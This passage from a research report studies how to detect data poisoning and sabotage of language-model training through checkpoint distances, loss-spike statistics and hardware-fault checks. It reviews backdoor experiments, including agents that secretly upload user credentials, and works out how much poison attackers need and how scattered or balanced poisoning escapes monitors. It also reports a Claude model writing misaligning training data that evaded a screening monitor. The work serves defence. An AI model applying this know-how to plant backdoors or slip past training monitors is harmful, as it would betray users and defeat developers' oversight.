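where t₀ is the starting step and c is called the diffusion exponent. In a random walk, where each move is independent of the earlier ones, c is 1 and the squared distance grows in proportion to time. Between steps 120,000 and 130,000 the weights came close to this, with exponents from 0.83 to 1.1. The exponents for the outputs were much lower, from 0.15 in the smallest model to 0.33 in the largest. Over ten checkpoints, the squared distance in weights therefore grows roughly tenfold, while the KL divergence,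 which is already a squared distance, grows only by a factor of 1.4 to 2.1.

An exponent below 1 means that each change tends to partly reverse the one before. If c is 0.2, successive changes in the outputs have a correlation of 2^(c − 1) − 1, or −0.43, so each change tends to undo a little under half of the previous one. The weights show hardly any such reversal. Kishino and colleagues suggest that training moves among many settings of the weights that give nearly the same outputs, so the weights keep drifting after the model's behaviour has largely settled.

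A limit on weight distance therefore has to grow with the gap between the checkpoints, but a limit on output distance late in training can stay nearly the same. For this reason, it is useful to compare each new checkpoint with the one ten checkpoints earlier as well as with its neighbour. Suppose that tampering adds a permanent displacement the size of one ordinary move between neighbouring checkpoints, in a direction unrelated to the drift. Over ten checkpoints, it would raise the squared weight distance by about 10%. With an exponent of 0.2, it would raise the KL divergence by about 63%, and the increase would last for ten checkpoints. Comparing outputs loses this advantage if the attack leaves the outputs on ordinary text unchanged, as a good backdoor does.

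These baselines may not carry over to the largest models. The output exponent rises with model size, and Pythia's learning rate fell throughout training after warmup, which probably explains part of why its checkpoints changed less late in training. *K2-Horizon* kept the learning rate at its peak throughout pretraining for all but its smallest model. In such a run, the distances between checkpoints may shrink much less.

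### Two bad runs and one bad file

Kishino and colleagues found several anomalies by measuring distances between checkpoints, and removed them from their data before the analysis. None of the anomalies was sabotage.

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine more copies of each of five small Pythia models, changing only the random seed. When Kishino and colleagues compared the final checkpoints of the 410M copies, the runs with seeds 3 and 4 lay much further from the rest than the rest lay from one another. Distances among the other runs were around 0.12, with a standard deviation of 0.007. Van der Wal and colleagues had identified the same two seeds from unusual final test scores and spikes in the training loss.

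Seeds 3 and 4 were the only outliers among 50 runs, including the five original ones. So 4% of runs went wrong without an attacker. If one run in 1,000 were sabotaged, there would be 40 accidental failures for each case of sabotage.

The comparison of final checkpoints also came too late to save either run. Van der Wal and colleagues found earlier signs in the weights. They computed statistics such as norms and variances for every checkpoint and fitted a model that sorted the checkpoints into five successive states. Long before their test scores fell, the two bad runs entered one state too soon and failed to make the normal transition to the next. But the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict a run's final performance reliably. They also standardized each statistic across all ten seeds, which a developer with a single run cannot do.

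The third anomaly was a single file, the 1B model's checkpoint at step 116,000. Its weights were abnormally far from those at both step 115,000 and step 117,000. Kishino and colleagues suspect that the checkpoint was not saved properly, and they excluded it. Their appendix gives no numerical threshold for the exclusion. They assumed that the distance between consecutive checkpoints changes smoothly, and this one clearly broke the pattern. They did use a numerical rule for passages, ranking them by their largest change in log-probability between neighbouring checkpoints and dropping the top 300.

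The distances between checkpoints can help distinguish a damaged file from a damaged run. If only the file between steps 115,000 and 117,000 is bad, the distances to and from it are both long, but the distance from step 115,000 to 117,000 should be normal. A lasting change to the model produces one long distance, which remains even when a checkpoint is skipped. An insider who overwrote a stored file without touching the running model would produce the first pattern, and the change would enter training only if a restart loaded that file.

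### Loss spikes

Loss spikes are sudden jumps in the training loss, and large runs have many of them. The K2 Team counts them with a score that adapts to the recent past:

z = (loss − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The median covers a trailing window of 1% of the run. MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of the loss from that median. The factor 1.4826 makes it match the standard deviation for normally distributed data. An episode starts when z exceeds 5 and ends once z has stayed below 2 for three steps. The rule comes from the team's earlier report, *K2-V2* (2025).

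The table gives rates per 100,000 steps. It includes only spikes on the path that led to the final model, and a rollback means going back more than 250 steps.

| Model in *K2-Horizon* | Spike episodes | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 11 | 0.5 |
| 3.7B | 20 | 0.1 |
| 7B | 37 | 3.9 |
| 32B | 9 | 1.2 |
| 36B | 3 | 0.5 |
| 375B, first phase | 40 | 13.8 |
| 375B, second phase | 30 | 4.6 |

If the loss followed a normal distribution around its median, z would be expected to exceed 5 about 0.06 times in the 210,000 steps of the largest model's first phase. The team counted 83 episodes in that phase, and another 184 in stretches of training that they later discarded. The median episode peaked at a z of about 17 and the largest at about 950. Such heavy tails make very wide control limits unreliable.

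A loss spike is weak evidence of poisoned data, because models trained on the same data can differ widely in how often they spike. The 7B and 32B models saw the same batches at every step, yet the 7B model had four times as many spike episodes. The 3.7B and 36B models also shared their batches, and their counts differed more than sevenfold. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) traces most of the height of a fast spike to a few tokens with very high losses. In one of its experiments, skipping as little as 0.2% of tokens removed the major spikes but made training less effective overall, so filtering out the text behind a spike is a poor remedy.

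Most spikes probably leave little trace in the distance between checkpoints. Half of the episodes in the 375B model's first phase lasted four steps or fewer, and with a checkpoint every 250 steps, a four-step episode has a 1.6% chance of including a checkpoint. But *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling language models, describes longer spikes that sometimes pushed test results close to random guessing. Ling's developers skip the affected update, put the data back into later batches, and lower the learning rate if the spike persists. These legitimate interventions also change the path that a monitor is trying to predict.

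Rollbacks complicate the record further. Near step 199,555 of its first phase, the 375B model's loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The spike recurred in five of the six restarts from step 199,500 that got far enough, and the team had to go back to step 196,000 to get past it. New spikes soon followed, and the team restarted from step 200,500 more than 40 times before going back to step 200,000 solved the problem. A monitor that compared checkpoints in the order they were created would sometimes compare one with a checkpoint from an abandoned branch, so it needs a record of which checkpoint each one was trained from.

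### Planned changes and restarts

Developers also cause jumps on purpose. The K2 Team discarded the optimizer's state when it changed the 375B model's data mixture. The loss averaged 0.88 over the last 2,000 steps before the change and 1.10 over the first 100 steps after it, and it was still 1.01 after 50,000 steps. The team's loss monitor sends a warning if five consecutive losses all exceed 0.95 and one exceeds 0.99. An average loss of 1.01 would trigger warnings almost continuously, and the team notes that the limits need retuning whenever the usual loss shifts.

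Changing the batch size can have a similar effect, according to *COPUS* (2026), a study of adjusting batch size during training. Developers usually raise the learning rate along with the batch size, but for a few steps the optimizer's running estimate of the gradient's usual size still reflects the old batch size. Those steps are too large, so the loss spikes until the estimate catches up. Switching datasets during fine-tuning can also make the gradients jump.

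Large training runs can restart dozens of times a day, so a security team cannot treat every restart as suspicious. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) counts 9,582 manual interruptions across the company's language-model training jobs in three months, mainly because engineers were changing code to speed up training or test new settings. Hardware failures add many more. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta expects a failure every 18 minutes at that scale. A restart alone should not increase the distance between checkpoints, because training normally continues as if it had not been interrupted.

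### Silent hardware faults

Faulty chips sometimes return wrong results without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. The effect on the model is similar to tampering, because something other than the data and the training code has changed the weights.

While Google trained the models described in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), its system checked for such faults by immediately repeating any step with suspicious measurements and comparing the results from each chip. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed real corruption, or about one confirmed fault in every 6,700 steps. Although 94% of the alarms were false, the system is worthwhile because checking an alarm takes only one training step. Checking an alarm between checkpoints thousands of steps apart in this way would take far more computation.

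On a Meta training job with about 32,000 GPUs, numerical errors and silent corruption caused 37 interruptions, or 5.5% of the total. Salpekar and colleagues traced them to seven machines, and the investigations took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion had jumped by more than ten million. Any measure of weight-space distance would have shown this jump. If each of the other weights had moved by 0.001, the norm of their changes would be about 1,400, while the 32 corrupted weights alone would contribute more than 50 million. The same measure would not reveal an edit that moved 32 weights by ordinary amounts.

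Many hardware faults are harder to spot from the loss. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) compared training on machines with real defects to training on a healthy one. The pretraining loss stayed similar, but the weights drifted away from those of the healthy run. On some of the defective machines, fine-tuning produced loss spikes, a few of which ruined the model. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) studied permanent and intermittent chip faults and also found many cases where the loss looked normal but the model ended up with different weights and behaviour.

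Other researchers inject the faults themselves. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, saw short spikes in the loss and the gradient norm, as well as lasting divergence in the weights. They limited the damage in models of up to 1.3 billion weights by flagging suspicious updates and recomputing the latest step. *TrainSDC* (2026) shows that the size of a spike is a poor guide to how much harm a fault does. Faults in the part of the network that decides which earlier words to attend to did more lasting damage, while faults elsewhere caused bigger but briefer jumps in the loss. An alarm tuned to large jumps would therefore tend to catch the less harmful faults.

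### Choosing a baseline

A run's own past is the baseline that takes the least compute, because it needs no extra training, and it automatically matches the model, the data and the hardware. However, it becomes outdated when the recipe changes, doesn't reveal poison that was there from the start, and shifts along with a slow attack. The K2 Team's median is taken over a window of 11,000 steps in a run of 1.1 million, so a higher loss that lasts for more than about 5,500 steps becomes the new median.

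Developers can use earlier runs of the same size to measure how much untampered runs differ. The distances between Pythia runs with different seeds were tight enough to make two bad runs obvious. This baseline requires no extra training if the runs already exist, but developers rarely train a large model several times with the same recipe. Direct weight distances between seeds are also of little use, because each run orders its neurons differently. Developers can compare outputs or summary statistics such as norms instead.

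Smaller runs are more practical. In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divided each model's training loss by its final value and found that the curves for models of different sizes nearly coincide. This near match requires the models to have the same learning-rate schedule, number of training tokens per weight, and optimizer timescale, which sets how long past updates affect the model. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) attributes most of the remaining difference between such curves to random seeds and little of it to model size.

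Bergsma and colleagues found a real fault this way. The loss of their 1.8B model rose visibly only after 90% of training, but a comparison with a 500M model showed that the problem had started at about 60%, when the run was restarted on a different allocation of computers. The cause was a numerical bug that appeared only at certain batch sizes per device. The smaller run used about 8% of the larger one's computation. An insider's change to the training code might show up the same way if it affected the loss.

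The final loss is unknown during training, so Bergsma and colleagues scaled the unfinished loss curve to fit the smaller model's curve between 25% and 50% of the run. A fault in that stretch would distort the fit, so the method could miss it. Deviations also occurred without a fault. Late in the longest runs, the larger models improved more than expected on the training data, though not on fresh text.

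Some evidence suggests that distances between checkpoints also carry over from small models to large ones. In Pythia, the KL divergence between neighbouring checkpoints stays within a narrow range after step 10,000, regardless of model size. van der Wal and colleagues measured how far the internal representations of language rotate between checkpoints, and found an average correlation of 0.94 between the trajectories of models with 14 million to 410 million weights. Rare events carry over much less well. The K2 Team's 3.7B model would have poorly predicted how often its 36B model spiked, even on identical batches.

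A parallel clean run of the same size would be the closest match, but it doubles the cost of training, and the two runs would still differ. With a different seed, the two 410M Pythia models would end about 0.12 bits per byte apart, roughly ten times the median distance between late checkpoints, so that difference could easily hide a change the size of one late checkpoint interval. Using the same seed and batches should bring the runs closer together, but both would then learn from any poisoned document in the corpus. Training the second run on a separately vetted corpus avoids this but introduces differences that have nothing to do with sabotage.

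## How much poison it takes and when it takes hold

An attack can stand out against a baseline only if it disturbs training enough, which depends partly on how much poison the attacker needs. Simple backdoors require very little poison.

### A nearly constant number of documents

Researchers used to describe poisoning by the share of the training data that an attacker controls, for example 0.1%. For a large model, that share is an enormous amount of text, so large models looked safer. Souly and colleagues tested this by training models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. The two larger sizes saw about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computation efficiently, and the two smaller sizes saw about 10, 20 or 40. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and trained each configuration with three seeds, for a total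 of 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the 600M model's training data and 0.00016% of the 13B model's.

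The backdoor also took hold after a similar number of poisoned documents at every model size, most consistently in the runs with 500. Since 100 documents were too few and 250 were enough, it probably took hold in those runs between the 100th and 250th poisoned document, or 20% to 50% of the way through training. Poison arrives at the same average rate before and after that point, so nothing in the data changes when the attack starts to work.

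In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the dataset. GPT-3.5-turbo learned to switch to German on more than 80% of triggered prompts after 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The learning rate made a larger difference than the dataset's size. In the dataset of 1,000 examples, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

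Not every attack follows this pattern. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes a fine-tuning attack on a model's opinions in which 2,000 poisoned examples mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000. This suggests that the share of poisoned examples mattered rather than the count, although the smaller dataset may already have been large enough. Experiments with agents show that more complicated behaviour can also take far more than 250 documents.

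### Backdoors that appear during clean training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor in models that act as agents, issuing commands on a user's computer. When the trigger appears, the agent runs a command the attacker chose. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. Each model then went through three stages of clean post-training: supervised fine-tuning on example answers and commands, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks with checkable results.

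One trigger was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which a user's own request might supply. With the file-path trigger, the finished 4B agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, and in about half of all single attempts. With the rare characters, these figures were 10.5% and 1.8%. Success rose with model size for both triggers. These results come from poisoned documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact. Poisoned sample conversations worked much less well. With the file-path trigger, they led the 4B agent to issue the command at least once in 32 attempts on 3.2% of prompts.

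The models showed almost no sign of the backdoor without the trigger. On a standard set of 300 command-line requests, they never issued the attacker's command after post-training. They issued it in at most 0.06% of attempts on versions of the test prompts without the trigger. The poisoned 4B models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

The attack succeeded more often after fine-tuning on clean data than at the end of pretraining. At the end of pretraining, the 4B models with the file-path trigger had an average success rate of 30.2% in 32 attempts, with the three seeds ranging from 1.3% to 85%. After supervised fine-tuning on clean data, the average was 92.0%. In the 1.7B models, it rose from 2.9% to 55.9%. Hu and colleagues explain that a pretrained model has not yet learned the chat format in which the agent works, so the association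 is already in the weights but rarely shows. Even a tester who knew the trigger would therefore see the largest jump during a stage with no poisoned data, and an investigator who dated the attack from that jump would restart training from a poisoned checkpoint.

In this study, 250 documents had no measurable effect in any of the five combinations of model size and trigger. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the corpus, the 4B agent responded to the rare characters on 1.4% of prompts in 32 attempts. With 50,000, it did so on 0.8%. The researchers attribute this drop to noise because each figure comes from one run. The constant count is therefore best taken as a finding about simple changes in text, such as gibberish or a change of language.

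Post-training can remove some backdoors. Souly and colleagues nearly eliminated their language-switching backdoor from a Pythia model by fine-tuning it further, but they used examples that directly opposed the planted behaviour, teaching the model to answer German questions in English. A developer who does not know about a backdoor is closer to the situation Hu and colleagues studied, where ordinary post-training left the backdoor in place.

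### A burst of poisoned batches

An insider who can alter the training data for only a short time would have to concentrate the poison. To test whether the timing of such an attack matters, Souly and colleagues took the 6.9B Pythia model's checkpoints at steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 and trained each on ten batches in which every sequence contained the language-switching trigger. They fixed the learning rate at its lowest value from the original run. All three checkpoints had learned the backdoor after four batches, regardless of how much clean text they had seen. With the original learning rates, the checkpoints needed about as many batches, though the results for the earliest one were noisier.

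The researchers fitted a formula to their Pythia results:

attack success = 0.0047^(0.37^β)

If β counts fully poisoned batches, which fits the result above, success rises from 0.5% before the attack to 14%, 48%, 76% and 90% over the first four poisoned batches. If checkpoints are saved every 1,000 steps, the entire rise would usually happen between two consecutive checkpoints.

Concentrating the poison in a few batches means more of it is needed. Four fully poisoned batches contain 4,096 sequences, far more than the 250 documents that sufficed for the gibberish backdoor. In further runs from the middle checkpoint, the researchers poisoned 10%, 25% or 50% of the sequences in every batch, every second batch or every fifth. The frequency of poisoned batches made little difference to the number of poisoned sequences needed, but denser batches required more of them. Souly and colleagues suspect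 that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and packing the same poison into fewer batches provides fewer updates. An attacker with enough time could spread the poison out to make it both more efficient and harder to notice.

Training on clean data weakens a backdoor slowly. After five fully poisoned batches at step 142,000, the researchers trained the model on clean data for the rest of the original schedule, about 1,000 steps. Attack success fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of clean steps, and the backdoor still worked some of the time at the end. In other runs with at least 1,700 clean steps, the speed of the decline depended on how the researchers had mixed the poison into the batches, but they compared only three mixtures and could not find a rule for this effect.

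After the burst, the model kept to English as reliably as before when the prompt had no trigger, and its scores on seven benchmarks stayed within one percentage point of the original model's. Unlike the sparser poison in the main Pythia experiments, however, the full batches sometimes made the model switch to German after a string that only resembled the trigger. Clean training soon corrected this, so a tester would have to try such strings shortly after the attack to see the switch.

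Timing has a stronger effect in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except after a trigger, and the poison worked best when they spread it evenly through training. Poison at the start mostly wore off during the clean training that followed. At the end, it worked if there were at least 100 poisoned examples and the learning rate stayed constant, but failed when the learning rate had fallen close to zero. A falling learning rate therefore gives some protection late in a run, when little clean training remains to wear off the poison.

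### A poisoned run and its clean twin

A direct test of a monitor would compare a poisoned pretraining run with an otherwise identical clean one. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) came close to this in *Train Once, Answer All*, where they ran ten experiments in one training run to save computation. They retrained OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about 1.5 billion weights, for 100,000 steps on 210 billion tokens. One experiment planted two backdoors, with the poison spread evenly through the run. One backdoor, using 0.1% of the data, made the model repeat its prompt, and the other, using 0.01%, made it produce gibberish. Both worked, as they had when other researchers planted them in separate runs.

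The original OLMo-2-1B served as the clean twin. It had the same starting weights, the same learning-rate schedule for the first 90,000 steps and the same batches in the same order, except for the text that the experiments replaced. After that point the experimental run lowered its learning rate to zero, so Bordt and Pawelczyk did the same with the original model, starting from its checkpoint at step 90,000.

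The final validation loss was 2.6100 for the poisoned model and 2.6088 for its twin. After 70% of training, the two training losses still rose and fell together from batch to batch. The norms of the input, hidden and output layers grew almost identically. The gradient norms stayed about the same size, but their fluctuations matched less closely. Bordt and Pawelczyk also trained the original model for ten steps on reshuffled data, which appeared to change the early losses more than all ten experiments did.

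The experiments together replaced 1.8% of the training data, about 16 times as much as the poison alone, so the poison's own effect on these measurements was probably even smaller. These results are strong evidence against looking for such poison in charts of loss or weight norms. They are weaker evidence against using weight-space distance, because two sets of weights can have equal norms and be far apart.

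In another of the ten experiments, Bordt and Pawelczyk replaced a whole batch with other text of the same kind at nine points in the run, then tracked the model's loss on that text. The loss was lowest about 25 steps after the model was trained on the batch, and later returned to the level of the twin that was never trained on it. A checkpoint saved hundreds of steps after a burst may retain little of this immediate effect, even if the backdoor persists.

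### Gaps in data screening

The evidence suggests that developers cannot rely on filtering out every poisoned document, so they also need to look for the effects of poison in checkpoints. The most effective poison in the agent experiments reads like ordinary technical documentation and has no conversation format that a filter could search for. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, asked a Claude model for training examples that would misalign a small research model without being flagged by a screening monitor like the ones Anthropic uses. Claude succeeded after enough attempts. The test favoured the attacker, since Claude could practise against the monitor, and screening is only one of several defences.

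Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found a problem that better screening of individual examples might not solve. In one harmless demonstration, they told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German. When they repeated the fine-tuning with the same 5,000 lists plus 100,000 clean ones, which the original model had written for other users, the resulting model answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others. Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone did not produce the effect.

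Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on regression. Suppose that a model's tendency to answer in German is a weighted sum of two features, the number task with strength 3 and the name Michael with strength 1. The poisoned examples always contain both, so they require only that

3a + b = 1

where a and b are the weights on the task and the name. Training tends to favour small weights, and the smallest solution is a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. On an unrelated question from Michael, the tendency is then only 0.1. The clean examples contain the task without the name and add the requirement 3a = 0, which leaves a = 0 and b = 1. The name now produces the behaviour by itself.

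The same examples can therefore be harmless in one dataset and create a backdoor in another. A developer who tested a suspicious file by fine-tuning a small model on it alone might find nothing. A monitor that follows the real training run could catch the backdoor because it measures the effect of the whole mixture, but only if the backdoor changes something the monitor measures. These experiments used small models and fine-tuning, so the effect may differ in the pretraining of a large model.

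### How many training steps the poison touches

The Pythia training run had 143,000 steps, each with a batch of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. A burst of five poisoned batches affects 0.0035% of those steps. If an attacker instead scatters 250 documents of about 1,680 tokens through a run of the same length, they land in about 250 different batches. This affects 0.17% of the steps, 50 times as many as the burst, but each poisoned document makes up only 0.08% of the tokens in its batch.

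The same calculation works for Hu and colleagues' 4B agent, which trained for about 122,000 steps of 786,000 tokens each. Their lower poisoning rates imply an average of about 200 tokens per document, so poisoning 0.1% of the corpus takes roughly 500,000 documents, or four per batch.

| Attack | Share of steps with poison | Poison in an affected batch |
|---|---|---|
| Five full batches, Pythia | 0.0035% | every sequence |
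| 250 documents scattered through a Pythia-length run | 0.17% | 0.08% of tokens |
| 2,500 documents, 4B agent | 2% | 0.03% of tokens |
| 0.1% of the corpus, 4B agent | 98% | 0.1% of tokens |

A burst falls into one or two checkpoint intervals, but its signal in the weights may still be small. Suppose that every training step has length 1 and that ordinary steps point in unrelated directions. The squared distance the weights move over 1,000 steps is then about 1,000. If five poisoned steps all point in the same direction, they add 5² = 25 instead of 5, which raises the total to 1,020 and the distance by 1%. With a checkpoint every 250 steps, as in the K2 Team's run, the distance increases by 4%. Real steps vary in length and their directions are related, but this estimate suggests that a burst could easily go unnoticed in a chart whose values vary by 5% without poisoning. A detector that uses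 an update's direction as well as its length might do better.

Scattered poison is even harder to detect. In the Pythia example, each interval of 1,000 steps contains an average of 1.7 poisoned documents among more than a million sequences. The gradient averages over all the tokens in a batch, so a poisoned document would need an unusually strong gradient to change a step noticeably. A run poisoned from the start also has no clean stretch for comparison, and the OLMo runs suggest that even a clean reference run can provide little contrast.

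### Why attack success can jump without an alarm

Testers measure attack success only on inputs that contain the trigger, whereas a monitor usually compares checkpoints on ordinary text. Suppose that one checkpoint practically always continues in English after the trigger and the next switches to German 99% of the time. The probability of an English continuation has fallen from nearly 1 to 0.01, so the KL divergence on a passage with the trigger is at least

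log₂(1/0.01) = 6.6 bits

For a passage of 972 bytes, the average length in the set Kishino and colleagues used, this is about 0.007 bits per byte. If only one of the 10,000 passages contains the trigger, the average over the whole set rises by 0.0000007. Neighbouring Pythia checkpoints late in training differ by 0.014 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.005. So although attack success has gone from zero to 99%, the attack may add as little as about one seven-thousandth of a standard deviation to the distance. It would add more if the model kept expecting German after several English words, but one passage in 10,000 would still have little effect on the average.

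A gibberish backdoor changes the probabilities more. If the model expects random tokens throughout the second half of a passage, the natural logarithm of that passage's probability might fall by about 1,000. The average KL divergence over 10,000 passages would still rise by only 0.00015 bits per byte. But the estimate that Kishino and colleagues use squares each passage's change, and this one passage would add

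1,000² / (2 × 10,000) = 50

in natural units, or 0.074 bits per byte. That is five times the usual distance late in training and would certainly raise an alarm. The same formula gives almost nothing for the language switch, where the minimum fall in the logarithm is only 4.6.

This sensitivity helps only if the passages contain the trigger and the developer doesn't discard passages that show extreme changes. A trigger that occurs in normal text, such as a company's name in a file path, could appear in the passages by chance. However, the agent backdoor with that trigger mostly appeared after the model had learned a chat format, so plain passages might not activate it during pretraining.

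A monitor that doesn't have the trigger can detect only side effects. For example, training on the language-switching poison might make German words slightly more likely everywhere for a while. A burst of full batches of poison would probably have larger side effects than scattered poisoned documents, but these effects need not grow in proportion to attack success. In the Pythia experiments, four batches were enough to establish the backdoor, yet without the trigger the model stayed in English as often as before.

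## How far poisoned models move from clean ones

Researchers have measured the side effects of poison by fine-tuning one copy of a model on poisoned data and another on clean data, then comparing how far each copy moved from the original model. Most of them trained adapters, small sets of added weights that take less computation to train than the whole model and can later be merged into it.

### The weight audit in *SilentCall*

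*SilentCall* plants a backdoor in agents that run commands on a user's computer. When the system date is in 2026, the agent runs the command the user needs and also one that uploads the user's credentials. The researchers made a poisoned copy of each of 3,181 ordinary conversations, with a 2026 date and the extra command. They trained clean Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights on the ordinary conversations, and poisoned versions on all 6,362. The backdoor worked on at least 99.6% of triggered requests.

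They measured the change in each weight matrix with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which compares two sets of numbers. For every value x, it takes the share of each set that is no larger than x, and it reports the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

Suppose a matrix has five weights, −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and training moves the third to 0.05 and the fourth to 0.15. The share of weights at or below zero falls from 60% to 40%. No other value of x gives a larger gap, so D is 0.2. If training instead swapped the first weight with the last, D would be zero, although the weights would have moved eight times as far by the usual norm. D is therefore insensitive to much of the back-and-forth drift of ordinary training, which is useful in a monitor, but it also does not detect any edit that leaves the distribution of values unchanged.

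The researchers compared 100,000 sampled values per matrix with the base model and took the largest D over all matrices. The table also includes their comparison of activations, the numbers the network computes internally.

| Distance from the base model | Clean | Poisoned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest KS statistic, 4B, end of training | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 |
| Largest KS statistic, 4B, matched steps | 0.0030 | 0.0058 | 1.95 |
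| Largest KS statistic, 8B, end of training | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 |
| Largest KS statistic, 8B, matched steps | 0.0280 | 0.0352 | 1.25 |
| KL divergence of activations, 4B | 5,877 | 6,136 | 1.04 |
| KL divergence of activations, 8B | 7,521 | 9,021 | 1.20 |

The poisoned model moved further than its clean counterpart on every matrix measured. But clean fine-tuning moved the 8B model about nine times as far as the 4B model, a much larger difference than the poison made, so a threshold set on one model would not work on the other.

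Sampling can also produce a nonzero D. Separate samples of 100,000 values from two identical matrices would give an average D of about 0.004, more than the clean 4B model's 0.0030. Some matrices had a D as low as 0.0014, which separate samples would almost never produce, so the researchers probably compared the same positions in both files. That reduces the sampling error, but the 4B result still comes from a difference of a few hundred weights in every 100,000.

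### Were the steps really matched?

Two passes through the data took 398 steps for the poisoned models and 200 for the clean ones. To check whether the extra training explained the gap, the researchers compared the poisoned models at step 199 with the finished clean models. The comparison is fair in that both had trained on each conversation about twice by those points.

However, the two runs had different learning rates. Both lowered them along a cosine curve, but at step 199 the poisoned run was only halfway through its schedule. Its learning rates up to that point add up to about 60% more than the clean run's total. Between steps 100 and 200 of the clean run, the total learning rate grew by about 25% and the KS statistic by only about 5%. At that rate, the mismatch would account for a difference of about 10%. This leaves most of the gap at 4B unexplained, but it could be a substantial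 part of the 25% gap at 8B.

The twins also had different random seeds, and there was only one clean run for each model size. The researchers acknowledge that their suggested limits, a ratio of 1.3 for the KS statistic or 1.15 for activations, are therefore not calibrated against ordinary variation. Each limit flags only one of the two models it was based on, because the 8B model falls below the first limit at matched steps and the 4B model never reaches the second.

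A further stage of training casts doubt on using this statistic to compare successive checkpoints. The researchers continued training the poisoned models with reinforcement learning that rewarded the malicious command when the trigger was present. After at least 1,000 more steps, the largest KS statistic had changed by less than 2%, even though this stage was meant to strengthen the backdoor. However, the backdoor already worked almost every time, and the learning rate was only a fortieth of the earlier one.

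### Activations and benchmarks

To compare activations, the researchers ran 500 conversations without the trigger through each model and recorded the activations at the end of the prompt. They say they can't distinguish the 4% difference at 4B from run-to-run variation because they have only one clean run. The 20% difference at 8B is more promising, but it also relies on a single clean run.

Benchmarks did not reliably distinguish poisoned models from clean ones. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the 8B base model scored 67.0, the clean fine-tuned model 55.3 and the poisoned one 55.6. Almost all of the drop came from fine-tuning. On XSTest, which checks for both unsafe answers and needless refusals, the poisoned models did slightly better than the clean ones. On BBQ, a test of social bias, the poisoned 8B model scored 7.7 points lower than the clean one,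 but the gap between the 4B models was only 1.6 points.

A single clean model can also be a poor reference. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the 4B base model scored 34.3 and the poisoned model 30.0, but the clean model scored 11.1. A monitor that treated the clean model's score as normal would have flagged the poisoned model's score as abnormally high.

### Poison counts, seeds and training loss

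The researchers also trained 161 versions of the 4B model with different numbers of poisoned and clean examples. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level, even when poison made up almost half of the data. Success became common with about 1,000 or more. As in the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data.

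Near the threshold, the result depended heavily on the random seed. Four runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples differed only in their seeds:

| Final training loss | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.2743 | 99.7% |
| 0.2763 | 88.6% |
| 0.2767 | 99.6% |
| 0.2809 | 23.1% |

All four losses lie within 0.007 of one another, so a developer could not tell from any one of them whether the backdoor had worked. The run where the backdoor worked least well also had the highest loss. Four runs are too few to establish a pattern, but this order makes sense because the training loss includes the poisoned examples, and a model that has learned them predicts them better. If so, successful poisoning would lower the loss, and an alarm for rising loss would miss it.

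Using too many poisoned examples makes a backdoor easier to detect. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, 20 of the 27 installed backdoors also ran the malicious command on more than 2% of ordinary requests. With 795 clean examples, the median rate was 94%. Comparing outputs on ordinary prompts would immediately reveal such a model, but an attacker can avoid this by using no more poisoned examples than clean ones. Only 5 of the 36 backdoors installed that way ran the command on more than 2% of ordinary requests.

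The models in the weight audit were trained on 3,181 poisoned examples, about three times as many as the backdoor needed in the sweep. An attacker who used only 1,000 would probably move the weights less.

### Poison that looks like ordinary data

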